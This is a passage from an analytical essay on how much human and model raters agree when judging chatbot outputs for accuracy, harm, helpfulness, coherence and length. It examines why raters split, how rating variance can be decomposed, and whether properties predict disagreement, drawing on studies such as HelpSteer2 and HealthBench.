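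It is less clear whether raters need a definition to judge completeness. To notice that something is missing, a rater needs an idea of what should have been there. Granqvist and colleagues let raters see notes on what the answer to each question should include, and completeness had the highest agreement of the four properties, with a kappa of 0.63. In *SocialPersona*, coverage had the lowest alpha of the three properties in the table, at 0.65. These studies show that completeness can be among the easiest or the hardest properties to rate, depending on the task and on what else the raters have to judge. They do not show that notes raise agreement, because the two coefficients are nearly the same.

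Raters agree least on factual accuracy when the subject is specialist. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored the factual accuracy of five models' analyses of financial reports. Alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.10, which is about the level expected by chance. The average scores all lay between 3.7 and 4.6, so the outputs may have differed too little for the experts to rank them consistently. Still, nobody could use these ratings to decide which analysis to trust. To score a whole analysis for accuracy, an expert has to know the facts and also decide how much a wrong growth rate matters compared with a wrong date.

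Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of 500 summaries that earlier raters had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and people checked the suggestions. They found factual inconsistencies in 128 summaries, about a quarter. When two people separately checked 150 examples, kappa was 0.73, so the new labels were fairly repeatable, although the checkers could not always decide whether a suggestion was an error.

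*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that judge models detected subtle inconsistencies even in datasets that relied on the majority vote of several experts. However, the people who settled these cases could read the model's reasons, which influenced their decisions, so a persuasive explanation may have led them to count some borderline cases as errors.

Planted errors avoid that problem, because the researchers know where they are. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical text, collected 834 sections that needed a further look. Human raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and in another 389 only a judge model had found an error. A further 35 contained errors that the researchers had planted and that everyone, including the judge model, had missed. The study selected these sections because something seemed wrong, so the numbers are not error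 rates. But the 35 sections do show that raters can unanimously find no error and be wrong.

A checklist may help raters find errors they do not think to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a system's answers to questions about scholarly papers. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any particular type of hallucination. False citations went almost unnoticed, though one expert caught an error in their own name. When given a list of error types to work through, five experts found false citations. They presumably already knew that a false citation is an error but had no reason to check for one.

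Raters also have difficulty marking the exact location of an error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 passages that human raters had marked and judged only 45.3% of the marks to be correct. That figure covers propaganda techniques as well as errors in texts written from data, so it doesn't measure factual errors alone. Marks made by language models were judged correct slightly more often, at 49.5%.

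### Refusal and harm

Anyanwu and colleagues found that the two raters never disagreed about refusals in 2,160 responses across the three languages. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both raters were confirming the results of a program that had searched the responses for phrases like "cannot assist". Without such help, refusals can be hard to classify, as Claude Sonnet 3.5's were in Van Doren and Ford's study.

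The results for harm are more of a challenge to the usual ranking. The raters split on harm less often than on helpfulness in all three languages:

| Language | Refusal | Harm | Comprehension | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| Yoruba | 0% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 5.8% |

In English, kappa was also higher for harm than for helpfulness for five of the six models. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 for harm and from 0.64 to 0.98 for helpfulness. Harmful responses were less common than helpful ones, which by itself would reduce the number of splits, but kappa allows for this.

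The guidelines probably helped, because they specified what to look for in each category of harm. A response to a request for dangerous instructions was harmful if it gave steps that someone could act on, and a piece of political manipulation was harmful if it contained made-up statements by real politicians. The harmful purpose of the requests was also explicit, so raters seldom had to guess what a user intended. To rate helpfulness, they had to decide whether a response engaged with the substance of the request, which leaves more room for opinion.

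The low figures for Yoruba reflect the models more than the language. Two of the models understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the prompt, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a greeting over and over. Raters will easily agree that such responses are unhelpful.

Kim and colleagues' raters had much more trouble judging harm. They disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses, or 27%, and the average kappa was 0.31. Here too the raters had a rubric, and all of them had relevant expertise. But the prompts included many everyday questions, and the possible harms were often subtle. A blind user who asks how to cook an egg may get the plainly dangerous advice to touch a hot pan. A Deaf user who asks about careers may get a list of jobs that Deaf people can do, which one reader might find practical and another insulting.

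Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was lowest for pity, with a kappa of 0.09, and for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, with a kappa of 0.18. Both figures are uncertain. The benchmark has only 11 prompts about pity and glorification, which makes 33 responses, so a few changed verdicts could change kappa a lot. The raters disagreed most often about the denial of human rights and advice about identity, where they split on a third of the responses. Kappa for pity may therefore be so low partly because the raters seldom called those responses harmful. The ratings suggest that pity is hard to rate, but they don't show that it is harder than every other category.

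The higher figures from the same study are for prompts, which were mostly written by people, not for model outputs. Raters agreed closely on which type of disability a prompt concerned (alpha 0.858), as expected, since the prompt often names it. Alpha was lower, at 0.632, for how harmful the prompt was on a five-point scale, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three kinds of severity: how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person.

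Some of this disagreement was about the level of harm rather than which categories were worse. The four raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A team could use these ratings with some confidence to find the worst categories, but if it removed every prompt scoring 4 or more, the results would vary greatly depending on the rater.

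Agreement about prompts also doesn't predict agreement about responses. Prompts about erasure received the highest average harm score of any category, 4.55 out of 5, but erasure was among the categories where raters agreed least about the models' responses.

### Helpfulness, coherence and fluency

In the initial ratings for *HelpSteer2*, raters agreed about as much on helpfulness (kappa 0.465) as on correctness (0.472), which suggests that quality is not much harder to rate than facts. They agreed much less on coherence (0.169), although it sounds more objective than helpfulness.

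The two properties tied partly because they overlapped. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". Correctness covers both whether the response's statements are true and whether it does everything the prompt asked for, so an accurate response that leaves out half the task loses marks on both properties. The correlation between the two scores in the final dataset was 0.94, so for most responses the raters were making something close to one judgement.

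Wang and colleagues published kappa at three stages, and the later figures look much better:

| Property | Initial kappa | After changes to the process | Final kappa | Standard deviation of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
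| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

The team clarified the guidelines along the way, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But it also filtered out disagreement between raters. When the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three closest ratings. It dropped raters who often disagreed with others. Finally, it removed responses whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. By the end, it had removed about half of all the ratings.

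Keeping only the raters who agree most can inflate agreement. If five people answered yes or no by tossing a coin, at least three would always match. Keeping only those three would make agreement perfect and kappa 1, although nobody had read anything. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and most responses in *HelpSteer2* never had five raters, but the selection still inflates agreement.

The last step filtered on helpfulness alone. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely tied to helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 each for verbosity and complexity. Filtering of this kind may be sensible for training a model on clear examples, but it does not show that people came to agree about what is helpful. We also cannot tell from the published figures how much of the earlier rise came from the clearer guidelines.

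Coherence has a different problem. The average score in the final data was 3.64 out of 4, so nearly all the responses were coherent and there was little variation for raters to agree about. With quadratic weights, kappa is roughly

κ_w ≈ 1 − D / 2σ²

where D is the average squared gap between two raters' scores and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is small, even a modest gap pulls kappa down. One can turn the formula round to estimate the gap from the final figures. The typical gap comes out at between 0.7 and 1 point for all five properties, and it is no larger for coherence than for helpfulness. This is only a rough estimate, and it applies to the filtered data. Still, it suggests that much of the difference between 0.43 and 0.79 comes from the responses and not from how well the raters understood the two words.

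Other studies had the same problem. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked five raters whether a model's reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. More than 80% of replies passed for every model, and the team ended up using the question mainly as a sanity check. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), alpha was low for rare events such as misunderstandings, even though the raters nearly always gave the same answer.

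A lack of incoherent outputs may not fully explain the low agreement on coherence, however. Coherence also had the lowest agreement in the table's results for *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, with an alpha of 0.535, and for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, with an AC1 of 0.51. AC1 does not drop sharply when a fault is rare, so rarity is a less likely explanation for the second result. Agreement on fluency was much higher, with an alpha of 0.769 for the Hindi texts and 0.79 in *SocialPersona*, the highest of that study's three properties in the table. A reader can often spot a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence without reading the rest, but has to follow the whole text to judge whether it is coherent.

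The Hindi study also shows that raters can disagree about a property even when it has a definite right answer. Every text was written either by a person or by a model, but alpha for origin was only 0.671, lower than for fluency. Raters could not look up the answer, so they guessed from the style.

There is less evidence about overall preference, where a rater picks the better of two responses. Subasic and colleagues found in a pilot study that people struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so they switched to a yes-or-no question. Their main study also had raters judge similarity to a human reply in content and in style. Across the three judgements, average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed about a quarter of the time. None of these studies measured creative quality, such as whether a story is original or a joke is funny, so they are not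 evidence for or against the belief that it is especially hard to rate.

### Length

None of the nine studies reports rater agreement on word count, presumably because a computer can count words. The closest property is verbosity in *HelpSteer2*, where raters agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness at every stage.

Verbosity in these guidelines, like "too long", depends on what the user would expect. In one example, the prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 2, the score for average length, although it is only eight words.

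*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* classes verbosity as directly measurable, unlike properties such as coherence and tone. That is true if verbosity means the number of words, or the number beyond some limit. The initial kappa of 0.342 suggests it is not true of verbosity as Wang and colleagues defined it, though part of the gap between verbosity and helpfulness again comes from the narrower spread of the scores.

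### What survives of the ranking

Raters can judge word count without a definition, but not wordiness. They can also judge factual accuracy without one when they compare a single answer with a verified one. It is doubtful that they can do so for long texts, even with the source on screen, and they can't for misleading statements. For specialist reports, they may not be able to at all. A team that groups all these factual judgments under "accuracy" will get a single agreement figure that describes none of them well.

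Harm is too broad a category to have a single place in the ranking. In one study, which used concrete rubrics and openly harmful requests, two raters disagreed on fewer than one response in 20. In another, which covered subtle harms to disabled people, two raters disagreed on more than one in four. The studies differed in their raters, prompts and rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the difference in disagreement came from the rubrics.

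The claim that quality is hard to judge is true of only some aspects of quality. Raters mostly had low agreement on coherence, relevance and clarity, but they agreed about as much on fluency as on factuality where the same people rated both. Agreement on helpfulness and correctness was equal in the one study that measured both on the same scale, mainly because the definitions made the two so similar.

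What the rater can compare the output with predicts agreement better than the name of the property does. Agreement tended to be high when raters could check against a verified answer, a policy document or a list of required content. It also tended to be high for fluency, where most native speakers already know the standard. It tended to be low when raters had to decide for themselves what a reader would infer or how much detail a question deserved. This pattern shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because raters in the data-to-text study had all the data in front of them and still reached agreement of only 0.55 on incorrect facts.

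## Why raters split

If two people rate the answer about leftover rice for harm, and one says yes while the other says no, their ratings don't show why they disagree. The cause matters to anyone thinking of writing a definition, because a definition can remove only some kinds of disagreement.

### Seven causes

Raters sometimes make mistakes, such as skipping a sentence or clicking the wrong button. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a person who twice scored a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's prompt. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.) The person gave it 1 point out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on the other, presumably without reading it. A definition will not prevent such mistakes, though shorter tasks may prevent some of them.

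Raters may also lack information, such as who asked about the rice. The risk is much greater for someone having chemotherapy than for a healthy student, so raters who picture different people will give different ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other began behaving like one. Raters can't work out which response the user wanted from a definition of "helpful". They would need more context, though guidelines can at least have all raters make the same assumption.

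Two raters who agree about how risky a piece of advice is may have different thresholds for calling a risk harmful. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2024) calls a task vague when the instructions do not make clear where to draw the line. A definition can draw that line, ideally with examples on both sides. But one line may not be enough, because a rater can be strict about one question and lenient about the next. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, which estimates how severe each rater is, to nine judge models answering ten questions about hate speech. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than its overall severity would predict.

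Sometimes raters attach different senses to a word. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Definitions are best at removing this kind of disagreement, provided the team defines the right word. Guerdan and colleagues imagine raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Both raters could accept the same definition of "derogatory" and still disagree. They need to know who William is and who is talking about him.

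Other properties have several parts, and raters give the parts different weights. Two people can agree that the rice answer is friendly, clear and wrong about toxins, but still disagree about whether it is good. A team can set the weights in a definition, or collect a rating for each part and weight the ratings itself.

Raters may also have different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists agreed little, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. On one of the eight factors, agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). They disagreed most about responses to people who were suicidal or harming themselves. In interviews, they described three approaches: one put safety first,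 one put keeping the person engaged first, and one paid more attention to culture.

Some of the psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Examples for each point on the scale might have narrowed those gaps, but the interviews suggest that they would not have resolved all the disagreement. A team can tell its raters to apply a stated standard whether or not they agree with it (*prescriptive rating*), or ask for their own views (*descriptive rating*). Under prescriptive rating, the psychiatrists might give matching ratings, but they would still disagree about what to say to a suicidal person. With only three raters, we can't tell how common each psychiatrist's approach is in the profession.

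Finally, a rater may have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. A definition could give this person a rule to follow, but the scores would then reflect the rule rather than the person's preferences.

A definition that removes disagreement can therefore remove what the team wanted to know. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. Kraus and Kroll conclude that teams should remove disagreement about surface features, such as word counts, as noise, but keep disagreement on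 tasks that draw on people's beliefs and experience. I think this is right for a team that wants to know what its users think, but a team that needs one policy on leftover rice still has to choose one.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Statisticians separate some of these causes by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = mean + item + rater + item-by-rater + error

The mean is the average of all the ratings. The item term is how far this answer's average rating is above or below the mean, and the rater term is how far this rater's average is above or below it. The item-by-rater term is how far the rater departs from their usual strictness on this answer. The error is whatever would change if the same person rated the same answer again. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out the calculation for ratings from 1 to 5, which is to square each term's deviations, add them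 up, and compare the totals.

Suppose that two raters score four answers for harm:

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

Rater B scores every answer one point higher than rater A, so they rank the answers identically but their exact agreement is zero. The squared deviations add up to 12, of which 10 come from differences between the answers and 2 from the difference between the raters. Alpha, computed with squared distances, is 0.71. The team could subtract each rater's average from their scores, or explain what the points on the scale mean.

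Now take two raters who rank the answers in opposite orders:

| Answer | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Raters C and D both average 2.5, and so does every answer. The item and rater terms are therefore zero, and all of the variation is item-by-rater interaction or error. Alpha is −0.75, and subtracting the averages would not change it. C and D may have opposite ideas of harm, or one of them may be reading the scale in reverse.

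Yes-or-no ratings make it harder to see that two raters differ only in strictness. Suppose B still scores every answer one point higher than A, and each says yes to any answer they would score 3 or higher. A says yes to answers 3 and 4, and B says yes to answers 2, 3 and 4, so they disagree only on answer 2. The same calculation now assigns a quarter of their disagreement to the rater term and three quarters to the item-by-rater term, even though strictness is their only difference. A small rater term in yes-or-no ratings is therefore only weak evidence that raters share a threshold.

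The team also can't separate item-by-rater variation from error if each rater sees each item only once. Error is measured by comparing a rating with the same rater's average for the same item. With only one rating, the average is that rating, so the difference is always zero. The team has to show raters some items twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their first answers. If C and D repeat their scores a week later, their disagreement is stable, and the team should find out what each of them means by "harmful". If C's scores change to 3, 1, 4 and 2, discussing what C means would waste the team's time.

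Raters change their minds often enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

The causes leave different traces, though some of them overlap:

| Cause | If the same rater judges the item again | Where the splits fall | Could a definition remove it? |
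|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rating usually changes | Scattered over items | No |
| Missing information | It changes if the rater imagines a different situation | On items with gaps in the prompt | No, but context or a shared assumption could |
| Threshold | It mostly stays the same | On borderline items, with one rater usually stricter | Yes, if it says where the line is |
| Sense of the word | It stays the same | On items where the senses give different answers | Yes |
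| Weights | It stays the same | On items that are good in one way and bad in another | Yes, if it fixes the weights |
| Values | It stays the same | On contested subjects, even with a shared rubric | Only by telling raters whose standard to apply |
| No opinion | It changes, sometimes a lot | On items with little to judge, or after a change of wording | Only by putting a rule in place of an opinion |

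Raters may split because they take a word in different senses, weigh considerations differently or hold different values, and these three causes can look identical in the ratings. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The team has to ask raters for their reasons to tell the causes apart.

### Preferences, and ratings without one

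*Diverging Preferences*, which first appeared in 2024, is an early attempt to count the causes of rater disagreement in real data. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets in which several people had compared or scored pairs of chatbot responses: HelpSteer2, including the ratings that NVIDIA had filtered out, and MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where every rater had at most a slight preference. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one response while another strongly preferred the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, sometimes assigning more than one to a pair.

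| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
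| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Some people want a list of things to consider, and others want a short answer. A definition could tell raters to prefer the shorter response, but then their ratings would reflect that rule and wouldn't show the developer how much detail users like.

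Zhang and colleagues estimate that style or unclear requests played a part in over 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements came from raters' tastes rather than mistakes. The counts don't firmly support this, because the researchers inferred the causes from the examples, and a difference in length is visible whether or not it influenced a rater. The researchers also sometimes disagreed about the causes, with an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for *HelpSteer2*. The mix of causes may be different for current models, especially the share of errors and refusals.

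More fundamentally, Ghafouri and colleagues question whether all the raters had a preference to begin with. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them because someone asked and they don't want to seem ignorant or unhelpful. Other people form a real preference on the spot, but it depends on what they happen to notice. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

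Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs of repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences formed on the spot and four to problems with the task, and judged that only one reflected a genuine but unsettled preference.

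This does not show that more than half of preference data is meaningless, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their conflicting scores and left out stable ratings. They also used content to identify non-attitudes, so a conflicting score for a routine greeting was almost certain to be classed as one. Inattention would produce much the same conflicts. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely but does not rule it out for any one rating.

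Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, where people score prompts for harm, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing its automatic shutdown. Most ratings were fairly steady, though. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of ratings moved by 15 points or less and 16.7% moved by more than 30.

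Inconsistent raters were a minority, but when the researchers removed the least consistent ones, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers took this to mean that inconsistent raters were biased towards leniency. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything 95 or more has little room to be inconsistent. Before removing inconsistent raters, a team should check that it is not just removing lenient ones.

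### What 186 physicians disagreed about

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Each physician read a conversation and a model's response, then decided whether the response met one of 34 written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion. Because they said "met" 77% of the time, that split rate corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.37.

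All of these physicians had a written criterion, so the 22.5% is the disagreement that remained despite it.

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what explains the variation in physicians' labels ("met" or "not met"). The criterion explained 15.8% of it, because responses meet some criteria far more often than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

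The model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses, which the physicians may have agreed about. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up around 60% of the variation in labels, including the small part due to some physicians being stricter than others. Of the 82 points of residual, about 59 are disagreement and 23 are differences between cases.

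The 2.4% for physicians may understate the effect of strictness. It implies that two typical physicians differ by about seven percentage points in how often they say "met", and that gap could by itself produce splits on up to 7% of cases. This is still far below the 22.5% of cases that split. Borgohain and Mariathas also identified seven physicians with unusual ratings, but removing their votes lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing the harshest raters would not solve the problem.

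The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed much more consistently, perhaps partly because the two studies used different formats. A psychiatrist who generally prefers caution can express that preference in every score on a five-point scale, but a physician who decides whether a response met one narrow criterion can express it only when the case is close.

The physicians split more often on close cases. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" verdicts as a rough measure of a response's quality. The physicians split on 1.9% of cases in the group with the highest pass rates and 38.5% in the group with pass rates below one half. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a case on which physicians split can't also have a near-unanimous verdict. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality estimate, the pattern was weaker but remained, explaining 3.0% of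 the variation in disagreement.

They also had access to labels that a separate group of physicians had agreed on, which described what was uncertain about each prompt:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians would split were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or phrasing was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25). This makes sense because physicians can agree that medicine has no settled answer and that a response should admit it, but each has to guess at the user's age or symptoms if the user left them out. In a separate comparison, physicians split on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of cases with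 enough.

These results come from comparing existing prompts, not from an experiment. Prompts with missing context may also have had harder criteria, such as whether the response asked for the right details. Physicians disagreed more often over criteria about seeking context (30.0%) than over any other group of criteria. Even so, the results suggest that a team should check its prompts for gaps before rewriting its definitions again.

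Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate stable differences of opinion from chance because no physician judged the same case twice. Chance could account for a large part of the disagreement. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked at the same atypical sample twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Does disagreement belong to properties?

Asking which properties need a definition assumes that raters split more on some properties than on others. Results from HealthBench seem to undermine this assumption. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion physicians applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, depending on the measure, so the criterion is a poor predictor of whether they will split on a particular case.

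But the percentages of variation explained are small partly because a split either happens or doesn't. Missing context more than doubled the rate of splits, from 13.2% to 28.0%, yet the uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. Similarly, if the criterion explains 3.9% of the variation and the average rate of splits is 23%, the rates for different criteria have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Physicians would typically split on 15% of cases for one criterion and 31% for another. This difference doesn't help predict a single case, but it matters to someone with a budget for 10,000 ratings.

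Few raters saw each case, usually exactly two (94.1% of cases), and this adds to the unexplained variation. If physicians are evenly split on a response, two chosen at random will still agree half the time, and the case will look uncontroversial.

The 34 criteria are also rather alike, since they all concern medical answers and a professional team wrote them for physicians to apply. Comparing them shows how much properties differ after that preparation, but not how an undefined property such as "harmful" compares with word count.

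A study of more varied properties found much larger differences. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven judge models the same definitions and had them score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. They split the variation in scores into differences between transcripts, differences in how high each model scored overall, and a remainder in which models responded differently to particular transcripts. On average, each part made up close to a third of the variation. But differences between transcripts made up 74% of the variation for sentiment and 13% for integrity. So at least for judge models, disagreement depends a great deal on the property.

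Their lowest figure was for a property with an exact rule. The models had to count specific terms, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. Differences between transcripts made up only 4% of the variation in this ratio. Raters have to be able to apply a definition, and these models were apparently bad at counting, which a short program could do better. They were also inexpensive models chosen in late 2025. Newer models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

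Both studies are consistent with the Appen ratings of harm, where agreement depended on the items as well as the property. A team can still use how often raters split on each property, on average, to decide which definition to write first. That average doesn't predict which new answers raters will split on, and Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting this from the text.

### When both answers are reasonable

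The physicians could choose only "met" or "not met", so a physician who thought either verdict was defensible still had to pick one. Two such physicians might pick differently and count as a split, even though they hold the same view of the case.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, use the term *forced choice* for making raters pick a single answer. Raters can instead select every answer they find reasonable, which gives a *response set*. For a yes-or-no question, a response set can contain "yes", "no" or both.

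Suppose 40 of 100 raters say the rice answer is harmful and 60 say it is not. When raters must choose "yes" or "no", this split can arise in two ways. The raters may disagree, with 40 finding only "yes" reasonable and 60 finding only "no" reasonable. Or all 100 may find both answers reasonable, and 40 happened to choose "yes". In that case, they all recognise the rice answer as borderline.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

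O = F(Eθ*)

A rater's response set is the set of answers they consider reasonable. The share of raters who give each answer depends on how many would hold each response set after careful thought, how likely a slip is to turn one set into another, and how likely raters with a given set are to pick each answer from it. Even if nobody makes a slip, the share who hold each response set provably can't be worked out from their answers unless the options offered match the possible response sets. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

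When raters find more than one answer reasonable, how they choose between them can have a large effect on the ratings. Suppose 20% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 40% only "no", and 40% both. If those who accept both choose "yes" a quarter of the time, 30% of the ratings will be "yes". If they choose it three quarters of the time, 50% will be, even though the same 60% of raters consider "yes" reasonable in both cases.

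If raters who are torn tend to answer "no" and a judge model tends to output "yes" in the same cases, the model will look inaccurate even when it would rate the same answers as reasonable as they do. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that such differences harmed the choice of a judge model more than raters' slips did, and that one rating per item on a task with a complete set of options was about as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without one. These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including that all raters who find the same answers reasonable choose among them in the same way.

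Some raters will probably use "maybe" to avoid thinking, so a team should also offer it on clear cases and see who still chooses it. If most of the splits turn into "maybe", the team can write a rule for borderline cases, for example that doubtful food advice counts as harmful. If some raters still answer a firm "yes" and others a firm "no", such a rule won't help, because the raters aren't in doubt.

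## Forecasting agreement before any ratings are collected

Before collecting ratings, a team doesn't know how well raters will agree on each property it wants to measure. It does know some things about each property, such as whether raters can find the evidence in the output or must imagine what a reader will do next. If these facts predict agreement, the team can use them to decide which definitions to write before paying for any ratings. Personality psychologists tested this idea directly, using ratings of people rather than chatbot answers.

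### Traits that people agree on

Friends of a student will often agree about how talkative he is and disagree about how much he daydreams. Funder and Dobroth (1987), in *Differences Between Traits*, studied why agreement varies from trait to trait. Students described themselves by sorting the 100 personality statements of the California Q-Set from least to most characteristic, and people who knew them sorted the same statements to describe them. Funder and Dobroth measured agreement on each statement, collected ratings of how easy each trait was to judge, and correlated the two across the statements. Agreement was higher on traits that were easy to observe. It was higher on traits related to extraversion than on those related to inner distress.

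John and Robins (1993), in *Determinants of Interjudge Agreement on Personality Traits*, also considered how evaluative a trait is, meaning how much praise or blame its name carries ("selfish" carries a lot, "talkative" little). They too found more agreement on observable traits, and less on evaluative ones. For neutral traits, people's descriptions of themselves matched their peers' descriptions about as well as the peers' descriptions matched each other. Self-descriptions matched less well for evaluative traits, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from people protecting their own image.

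That motive should not affect someone rating a chatbot's answer. "Observable" also means something slightly different for text. One friend may have missed the party where the student was talkative, but every rater sees the whole answer about leftover rice. Properties differ in whether they show in the answer's words or only in what happens to the person who follows its advice.

A third study, *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 1989), helps explain why evaluative words cause problems. Most people consider themselves better than average, and the study found that this effect was stronger for ambiguous traits, such as being sophisticated, than for narrow ones, such as being punctual. An ambiguous trait can describe many kinds of behaviour, and people seemed to choose a private definition that suited them.

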